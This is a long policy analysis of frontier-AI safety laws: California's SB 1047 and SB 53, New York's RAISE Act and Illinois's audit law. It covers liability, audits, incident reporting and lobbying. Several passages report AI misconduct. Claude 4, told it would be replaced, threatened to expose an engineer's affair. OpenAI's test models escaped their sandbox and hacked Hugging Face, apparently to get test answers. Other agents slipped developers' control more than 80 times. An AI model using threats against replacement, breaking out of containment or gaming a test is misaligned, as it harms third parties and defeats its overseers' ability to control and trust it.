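Wiener denied writing SB 1047 in secret. In 2023 he published an outline and texted the link to investors and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, but got almost no response. He then sent a draft to people who later opposed the bill, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. He said the fight began about three months after he introduced the bill, when several X accounts with large followings attacked it.

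If he is right, consulting people even earlier would have achieved little, because few companies study a bill until it looks likely to pass. But Ball's complaint was that Wiener took too long to change the core of the bill after critics had begun to object.

### The report Newsom asked for

Three academics led the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment. Wiener counted two of the three as opponents of SB 1047. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, its recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed. The exception was legal liability, which the report did not seriously discuss.

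Wiener had left liability out of the first version of SB 53 before the report came out. But the report made liability harder to bring back, because it would have been the only major part of the bill without the experts' support.

The report was very useful to Senator Scott Wiener politically. His office's September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, presented SB 53 as carrying out the recommendations of Newsom's own group, although the experts had not endorsed any bill. The release also stated that SB 53 imposed no new liability for AI harms. To veto the bill, Newsom would have had to explain why he was rejecting advice he had commissioned, partly from people who had agreed with him about SB 1047.

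The experts also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had demanded in his veto message. They wrote that evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their March draft.

But their authority had limits. They recommended independent checks on safety practices, but the sponsors still lost the audits. They also warned against using company size to decide which developers the law covers, because small developers can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. The final bill still reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited the experts' warning in opposing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing the day before the Assembly voted.

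Newsom still signed SB 53, a year after complaining that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that met the new thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The report seems to have done more to make passing a law politically acceptable than to shape what the law contained.

### What the sponsors gave up

Bargaining over SB 53 continued even without liability in the bill. The bill was strongest in July 2025, after Wiener added disclosure rules based on the report. Legislators then weakened it twice before the final votes.

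| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New liability for harm | Yes | None | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million in computing | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
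| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The amendments of 29 August, when the bill came out of the Assembly's appropriations committee, removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold. Many accounts date the loss of the audits to September, but Transformer reported both changes before the next round of amendments appeared on 5 September. A spokesman for Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for which edit.

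The higher revenue threshold was probably the smallest concession, because the five leading companies in California stayed above it. Smaller developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must still report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each model.

The penalties fell much further. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that took $1 billion of computing to train could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation. SB 53 allows $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. This penalty is for failing to publish a plan, follow it or report an incident, and victims could still sue for a disaster itself. The San Francisco Public Press's calculation that a disaster with 50 victims would cost a developer $20,000 per life is therefore a little unfair to the law.

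Losing the audits makes no practical difference until 2030, when they would have started, and the legislature could restore them before then. In September 2026 OpenAI backed California bills to set up a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

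But another late amendment, on 5 September, made the loss worse by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Outside specialists whom a company hires to test its models are therefore not covered. Transformer had already pointed out that without audits, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on someone inside speaking up.

The same round narrowed the duty to report incidents. The July draft would have required a company to tell the state if someone stole or altered a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The final law requires this only if somebody is hurt as a result, by which time a report may be too late to help. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft is dangerous because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

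One amendment, by contrast, broadened the bill, which had defined a catastrophe as harming more than 100 people. Wiener lowered the number to 50 after Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked him in a hearing where he had got it.

### What they kept

The most important provision to survive from SB 1047 is the rule that a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Most leading companies already had such plans, but they were voluntary. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that ignores its plan.

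The plan can still be weak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists ten subjects that the plan must address, including cybersecurity and when to involve outside testers, but the bill sets no standard for any of them. Rozenshtein asked Wiener on the podcast whether a company could state that it had no safety policy. Wiener said it could, and that he was counting on public embarrassment to prevent this. The committee read the bill more strictly and said a large developer must write a plan. The difference hardly matters if a few vague paragraphs count as a plan.

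A company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. SB 53 makes such changes easier to see but doesn't forbid them.

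One reason SB 53 asks so little is legal. The US Supreme Court allows governments to compel businesses to disclose information that is "factual and uncontroversial", and Rozenshtein expected somebody to challenge SB 53 under that rule. A company that only has to describe what it already does would have a weaker case than one that had to speculate about catastrophes. Wiener knew the danger from his time on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, where he had passed a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. The city was losing in court and had to repeal it. By replacing liability with disclosure, Wiener avoided one fight with the industry but took on a constitutional risk.

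California already protected employees who reported that their company was breaking the law. SB 53 also protects those who report a serious danger even if no law has been broken, which is likely to be the usual case in an industry with so few rules. The new protection covers only employees whose jobs involve dealing with safety risks, but large developers must also give them an anonymous internal way to report concerns and update them monthly on the company's response.

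Revanur was proudest of keeping the rules on unreleased models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use. The industry also gained from the September amendments, which took these assessments out of the published documents. The public cannot read the summaries sent to the state.

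### Who changed sides and who went quiet

Alexander had doubted that any hidden group of opponents would accept a weaker bill. Companies' and critics' positions on the two bills are fairly good evidence of whether he was right.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then mildly in favour | Supported it |
| Dean Ball | Opposed | Thought it could be worth doing |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
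| OpenAI | Opposed | Took no formal position, lobbied for another way to comply |
| Google | Opposed | Took no public position |
| Meta | Opposed | Registered no position |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Led the public campaign against it | Registered no position |

Only Anthropic and Ball clearly changed position, and Anthropic had always been the easiest large developer to win over. Anthropic wrote to legislators that it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047, and it contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

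Ball's own response to SB 53 is better evidence for the case he had made. He had called SB 1047 fundamentally flawed even after Wiener's amendments. When he told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident Newsom would sign SB 53, he had recently left a job as an AI adviser in the Trump White House. He didn't think disclosures about biological risk would reassure the average American, "but that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

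The other large companies mostly objected less publicly to SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047. For SB 53, the Assembly committee listed five opponents and four more groups that were opposed unless Wiener amended the bill further, though it warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Transformer heard that companies now complained mostly in Wiener's office, not in newspaper articles.

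In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 had warned that liability would stifle startups and that developers might go to jail. Their objections to SB 53 in 2025 were about paperwork, the loss of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. They also wanted the law to cover small developers of dangerous models, which the Chamber said it had argued in 2024 too, though much of the opposition to SB 1047 had demanded the reverse. Nathan Calvin told Transformer that some of the opponents would never be happy.

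OpenAI's position on SB 53 is the hardest to classify. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the company had stopped formally opposing the bill but was still lobbying against it, in the same months it had a subpoena served on Calvin. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

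This proposal would have removed SB 53's central duty, which is to publish a safety plan, though it sounds like a request to avoid duplication. Companies that sign the European code have to write a plan and show it to regulators, but they don't have to publish it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal rules instead, but only if those rules are at least as strict.

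Meta and Andreessen Horowitz changed tactics rather than accepting the bill. By the time it reached the Assembly floor, both were funding new political committees to fight AI regulation.

Ball and Alexander were both partly right. The companies fought less hard once liability was gone, so in that respect Ball's advice worked. But Alexander had asked who would accept a *slightly* weaker SB 1047. SB 53 is much weaker, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz still did not support it. The industry kept asking for cuts until the last week.

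Legislators' votes changed less than the companies' tone. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. Both times 64 members voted, so the narrower bill won over some opponents but did not reduce the number who avoided voting. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. Senators had voted 37 to 0 for an early version of SB 53, before Wiener added the disclosure rules. Those rules alone seem to have lost him nearly as many Senate votes as liability, disclosure and audits together did in 2024, although some senators were new and the no votes may reflect party loyalty.

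### What else had changed

The legislature passed both bills, so the main question is why Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047. Liability was an obvious difference between them, but much else had changed by September 2025.

AI had advanced since Newsom considered SB 1047, and the Assembly committee's analysis included evidence that was not available then. It described OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that outperformed human experts on some tests, and an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4, told that an engineer was about to replace it, threatened to reveal the engineer's affair.

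Newsom also had a stake in the second bill, because his experts had provided its main ideas and his office had helped negotiate the text. Wiener told KQED in 2026 that he had "worked very hard with the governor" on a bill "that he would sign". In 2024 Newsom did not hint publicly at his doubts about SB 1047 until twelve days before he vetoed it, after the legislature had finished work on the text.

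The campaign for SB 1047 also helped SB 53. Revanur suggested that SB 53 might not have passed in the same form without the earlier bill. Some of the old coalition returned. SEIU's California branch, the state labour federation and the Iron Workers had not signed Encode's letter, but all three registered support with the Assembly committee.

The fate of the audits helps to separate these causes. Newsom's experts had endorsed independent checks, newer models had made the risks more vivid, and legislators had already passed a bill with audits in it. All three changes favoured keeping the audits, which would not have taken effect for more than four years, yet the sponsors could not save them. Liability had much less expert support and much stronger opposition, so it is hard to believe that it would have survived.

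This supports the view that dropping liability was necessary in 2025, but it doesn't show that dropping it would have been enough in 2024. Newsom would have received a transparency bill that year without a report of his own, while hearing from the same donors. He might have signed it or asked for a study first. Revanur believes that SB 53 was probably the strongest bill he would have signed at the time. The late cuts fit her view, though as a sponsor who had just given up audits, she had a motive to believe it.

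### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of the company's own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

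Under a voluntary system, the same accusation would only have embarrassed the company. Because the plan is now binding, outsiders can compare it with what the company did and ask the attorney general to act. They cannot sue under SB 53 themselves, and the state has to decide that the breach is worth pursuing.

A much more serious event that July showed a drawback of the September amendments. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

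SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state that its models had escaped their sandbox, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. Other harm must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage.

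The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED read this exception as covering OpenAI's experiment. That reading is debatable, because the experiment measured hacking, not deception. But even if the exception didn't apply, the state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

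The September amendments had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, so an earlier draft might have required OpenAI to report the escape. Even then, OpenAI would have reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, which publishes only anonymous summaries once a year. Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. Calvin was more alarmed by OpenAI's admission that such an escape might happen again, which he called "pretty nuts".

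### From disclosure to liability

Some supporters of SB 53 hoped that disclosure would still lead to liability indirectly. Woodside called it "evidence-generating policy", meaning that what companies reveal now can guide later rules. Transformer suggested that disclosure could also help people who sue, because published safety plans would show judges and juries what the industry considers reasonable care.

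Suppose a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack on a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital has to prove, among other things, that the developer did not take reasonable care. Without published safety plans, its lawyers might spend years trying to find out what the developer and its competitors normally do. SB 53 requires large developers to publish these plans, so the lawyers can argue, for example, that four of the five large developers promised a certain test and the defendant did not. If the defendant promised the test but skipped it, its plan also shows that it knew the test was needed. SB 1047 would have directed courts to make much the same comparison, whereas SB 53 does not specify how courts should use the plans.

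The comparison helps only if some of the plans are good. If all five companies promise little, a defendant can argue that it was as careful as the others. American courts don't have to accept that defense. In 1932, a federal appeals court found against the owners of two tugboats that had no working radios, even though most tugboat owners didn't supply radios. But a judge may hesitate to decide that an entire industry is careless about a technology that few outsiders understand.

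Companies may also respond by promising less. A detailed plan gives the attorney general more to enforce under SB 53 and an injured person more to quote in court, so a vague plan carries less legal risk. Competition and fear of public embarrassment may lead companies to promise more, but the law itself gives them little reason to write an ambitious plan.

### What California sued over

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in the state's first big lawsuit against a frontier developer over its safety practices. The suit did not depend on SB 53. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and much more general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights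 that a whole community shares.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from them and pay penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. One defendant would have to commit 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. But courts can find a great many violations when a company misleads the public, and the older law applies even if no one was injured.

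The complaint uses disclosure roughly as Transformer predicted. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Part of the case depends on those assurances and policies. But OpenAI made many such statements voluntarily, so they don't show that SB 53 was needed. SB 53 stops a large developer from avoiding the problem by saying nothing, because the developer must now publish a plan and must not make materially false statements about following it.

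Other plaintiffs have also sued AI companies under existing law. Florida sued OpenAI earlier in 2026 on ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta used. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by quoting the companies' own warnings, including one from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

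These cases support Kohler and Klaus, who thought that existing law already made developers liable for carelessness. But the cases are only accusations so far, and the courts may reject them. If that happens, advocates will have a stronger reason to regret giving up SB 1047's liability clause.

SB 1047 might not have served Bonta better. Its duty to take reasonable care applied mainly to releasing a model, and the attack came from a test. The duty also concerned critical harms, and OpenAI could have argued that a break-in affecting five customer datasets fell far short of that. But a court might have accepted the escape as evidence of an imminent threat to public safety, which carried far larger penalties.

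The attorney general's loss of access to information may have mattered more. SB 1047 would have let Bonta demand a company's unredacted safety protocol and read an outside auditor's report on whether the company followed it. SB 53 lets companies withhold trade secrets from the published plan and, as the San Francisco Public Press noted, gives the state no authority to inspect what they removed. Bonta had to use subpoenas, and complains that OpenAI answered them with little more than public information and redacted messages. He did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

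OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a negligence case, that would be an argument about what is normal in the industry. If the other developers' published plans are no better than OpenAI's, its lawyers can cite them too.

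## New York and Illinois: whether a weak first law limits the next one

The gaps in SB 53 would matter less if another state filled them. Large AI developers sell their models across the country, so a law in New York or Illinois could still impose on them a duty that California's legislators gave up in 2025. Advocates disagreed about whether SB 53 had made such a law more likely.

Some saw a weak first law as a minimum that later laws would exceed. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that later states have a "second-mover advantage", because their governors have watched another governor get credit for signing an AI safety law, and their legislators have watched colleagues elsewhere withstand the lobbying. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, also expected first laws to be improved on. He said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* that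 he would call it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. State legislatures revise their laws often, and New York passed 774 laws in 2023, when Congress passed 27.

Others feared that SB 53 would limit later laws. Revanur's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked whether a weak law in California would lower the standard for what other legislators considered sufficient. This could happen because companies that already comply with SB 53 lose almost nothing if another state copies it, but they can attack a stricter bill as the start of a patchwork of state laws. A governor who wants to sign an AI bill without a fight then has a politically safe model. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

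Bores already knew from an earlier bill that copying California could win the technology industry's support. That bill, which restricted companies from claiming ownership of what employees invent in their own time, copied a California rule exactly. The industry supported it despite the restriction because matching California's rule meant no additional work for companies.

### What Bores changed after SB 1047

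Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, for almost five years. He sent the first draft of his bill to the major AI developers in August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By early 2025 he was describing the bill as an answer to SB 1047's critics, some of whom he thought had argued in good faith. *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, an MIT Technology Review article carried by Government Technology, lists what he had taken out.

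The draft created no new government body, which addressed the complaint about bureaucracy. It also had no shutdown requirement, which avoided the argument over open models. Bores left out the public computing cluster too, making the bill smaller, as Ball had wanted.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models was harder to address. Bores answered it with a clause on knowledge distillation, the use of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. He wrote the clause largely in response to DeepSeek, whose cheap models had startled the industry. A model distilled from a frontier model would itself count as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million.

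The clause covered less than this suggests, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that distilled a single dangerous model for $6 million would have had no duties under the bill. At $5 million per model, it would have had to distil about 20 models before the bill applied.

Bores also tried to avoid the charge that he had compromised too late. He told Nathan Labenz, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, that he had started by accepting about 95 percent of the public criticism of the previous year's bill. He then sent two drafts to five or six large AI developers and incorporated most of their edits before publishing the bill in March 2025. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that some California venture capital groups declined to send detailed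 edits and later became some of the loudest opponents. Wiener had a similar experience when he circulated his outline in 2023. Early consultation seems to help with companies that want a workable bill, but to do little to reduce opposition from companies that don't want any bill.

Around May 2025, Labenz suggested a further concession, in which the bill would only require companies to publish a safety plan and would not ask a court to decide whether a risk was reasonable. Bores replied that the bill was already the result of many compromises, the same answer Alexander gave Ball. Bores named four parts as essential: the safety plan, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

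### The bill that passed in June

Two of the four provisions were dropped within weeks. The text the legislature passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains no audit requirement or section on whistleblowers. New York already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, but Bores had wanted to protect those who warned of catastrophic risks even if no law had been broken.

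In June 2025 Wiener had not yet added disclosure rules to SB 53, so a weaker law in California can't have caused these losses, including the removal of audits in Albany.

The June bill was still much stronger than the final version of SB 53. Its most important provision banned large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. Deployment included using the model inside the company, except to develop or test it.

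Bores presented the ban as a way to make companies act on their own test results, as tobacco companies had failed to do when they learned that cigarettes caused cancer. The ban was broader than that because its text did not mention a company's tests, so a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if those tests had found nothing. In this respect the RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 than to a transparency law.

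The ban also revived the sounder version of the open-source objection. Labenz pointed out that Meta might have to keep a sufficiently capable model to itself. Bores did not deny this, but said the bill was neutral about open models and that their developers should weigh the risks of release like anybody else.

Other parts of the RAISE Act were milder than SB 1047. It kept the phrase "materially enabled", which Ball had found too vague, but narrowed it for cases where a person did the harm. The developer would then be responsible only if its actions were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those actions, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

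The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, whereas SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the cost of the model.

### Hochul's rewrite

Under a practice called chapter amendments, New York's governor can negotiate changes with a bill's sponsors after it passes, sign it once they agree, and leave the legislature to enact the changes early the next year. Bores had told Labenz that this was an advantage over California, because the bill could be updated as the technology changed between June and December.

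In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's, with minimal changes. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* attributes this to two people who had read the proposal. One of them said that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling". AI companies had been asking for a closer match with SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. But Hochul apparently went further than the local industry wanted, as Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording.

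The sponsors won back a few provisions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The legislature then passed the agreed amendments (58 to 1 in the Senate, according to AI Law Wiki), and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the June bill, her proposal and the amended text (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

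| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
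| What counts as an incident | Events that show an increased risk | Mostly harm that has already happened | Mostly harm that has already happened |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is the best-known provision to survive, but it is a smaller victory than it looks because it applies to far fewer events than the June bill would have covered. A company must now report once it has good reason to believe an incident has happened, whereas Hochul's proposal would have let it wait until it was certain. However, the final text adopts SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The June bill would have covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was evidence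 of increased danger. A break-in like the one OpenAI's models carried out at Hugging Face would probably have met that test.

The sponsors' most useful gain may be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. It can write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements, without waiting for the legislature. The June bill let the attorney general read a company's safety protocol with almost nothing blacked out, access that Bonta lacked in California. The final text dropped that right, but the office may require companies to send it their safety plans, which could make up for the loss. Its power over reporting probably would not extend to banning dangerous releases.

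The sponsors also changed some wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while Hochul's version required them only to describe how they approached it. Bores told Route Fifty that the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling".

### Harmonised or pulled down

Hochul justified the changes in her signing memo by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable" risk, since a developer could not have known in advance where a court would draw the line. But it doesn't explain why she replaced a $100 million spending threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold, or a $10 million penalty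 with a $1 million one, because the old figures were as specific as the new ones.

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, viewed the result favourably. New York, the second state to regulate frontier AI, had adopted California's definitions and main disclosure duties, so developers faced little extra work. People who wanted Congress to override state laws had predicted a flood of conflicting rules. Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment for much the same reason. Phillips-Robins and Singer also noted that legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced similar bills.

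Lapowsky's sources thought Hochul's copy of SB 53 was nearly worthless. When states copy each other's privacy laws, each new law gives rights to people who had none. SB 53 regulates developers, and the large ones already had to follow it, so repeating it in New York mainly lets a second attorney general punish violations. One source saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill. The American Prospect added that OpenAI and other large companies had helped to weaken the California law. Hochul was asking New York's legislators to accept concessions they had taken no part in making.

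Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. Identical rules save companies money however strict they are, so the benefit Phillips-Robins and Singer describe would have been just as large if California had raised its law to match the June bill. Bores wanted uniform rules too. In the spring he had told Labenz that complaints about a patchwork carried little weight while no state had passed anything, and that states could agree on a standard once one of them had. By December California had passed a law, but it was weaker than the June bill.

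SB 53 probably made New York more likely to enact a law but less likely to enact a strong one. Transformer reported in October 2025 that insiders considered an outright veto unlikely, especially now that Newsom had signed SB 53. Without SB 53, Hochul could still have weakened New York's bill through chapter amendments, but she would have had to write a replacement and defend it clause by clause. With it, she could offer a text that another Democratic governor had signed and the companies were already preparing to follow.

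Hochul's conduct also complicates Revanur's point about credit. When she signed a bill she had tried to replace with California's, she announced on X that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation." If governors can claim that much credit for copying another state's law, wanting credit gives them little reason to go further.

### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois did go further. Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. No other state had required this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

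Two Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, sponsored the Illinois bill, and only five Republican senators voted against it. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Scott Wisor of Secure AI helped shape the bill, and his colleague Thomas Woodside worked on SB 53. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) reported that New York already required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for its law to apply. But the final New York text contains no such requirement, so Illinois was restoring an audit duty that both California and New York had dropped.

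Sources also differ on when the law takes effect. Most of it does so on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two stages and lists the safety plans and audits separately from the main stage. Dougherty's date of 1 January 2028 is probably for the second stage. If so, audits will start two years earlier than they would have under the July 2025 version of SB 53.

An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. Wisor pointed out that a company can promise four precautions, take all four and pass its audit, and still release something dangerous. He wanted outsiders to assess the risks directly and judge whether a model was ready for release. Hochul had removed a similar question from the New York bill.

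TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because there were no national standards for AI safety. How subjective the audits are will depend on the plans. Any competent auditor can establish whether a company ran a test by the date it promised. But if the plan promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate or accept the company's opinion.

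When the New York bill still contained audits, Labenz raised a concern with Bores about developers paying their own auditors. He said the organisations that test AI models choose their public words carefully because they can work only while the companies give them access. A developer that hires its own auditor could prefer a lenient one. Bores called this a real risk that he would watch. He compared the audits to the security reviews that AI companies already demand from their suppliers, which private firms also carry out.

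### Which prediction did better?

The day after the Illinois legislature passed the bill, Revanur cited it as proof that losing the audits in California had not stopped others from requiring them. She said California's law had made her job easier in New York and Illinois.

The details support her better than the headline does. Illinois gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's final law has both the shorter deadline and the higher penalty for repeat violations, while SB 53 has neither. The small improvements that Bores and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, saved in December 2025 were therefore in Illinois's law seven months later, as one would expect if each law serves as a floor for the next.

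It is harder to say that California's example caused the easy passage in Illinois. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, though it had not supported SB 53, and the technology had become more alarming. At the signing, Didech alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. In those circumstances, Illinois legislators might have voted for audits even without SB 53.

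New York remains the clearest evidence that a weak first law limits later ones, but its example may matter less than it seemed to in December 2025. A company that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest requirement in each area. If Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor, the developer must hire one regardless of what New York's law requires. Advocates therefore need only one large state to go further than California, and the others can copy California's law without undoing the gain. This works only for duties that apply to the company as a whole, and no state has yet enacted the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

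SB 53 has held later states back most in the choice of which companies to cover. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act both measured a developer by what it spent on computing, but SB 53 went by revenue. Hochul copied its $500 million threshold, and Illinois adopted it too. However, a company can train a very powerful model before it sells anything. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which was thought to be doing large training runs without any revenue. The June bill would have covered such a company once its spending passed $100 million. Under all three states' laws, it can spend far more than that without having to publish a safety plan or, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

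## Whether states should wait for Congress

Congress could replace the three state laws with a national standard, or it could forbid them without setting one. Opponents of SB 1047 had said in 2024 that California should leave frontier AI to Congress, and supporters had to decide whether this was good advice or a way to prevent any law from passing.

### The federal objection

On 15 August 2024, eight California Democrats in the US House, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this an unusual venture into state politics. They defended open models and argued that developers could hardly certify certain outcomes without undermining users' rights, including privacy, Roll Call reported. Pelosi soon issued her own statement, writing that many members of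 Congress considered SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED.

Lofgren made the plainest case for leaving AI regulation to the federal government. In their letter to the speaker of the Assembly, she and Eshoo pointed to their work in Congress, including the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to a risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. After the veto, Lofgren said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress and the administration were "moving on AI governance".

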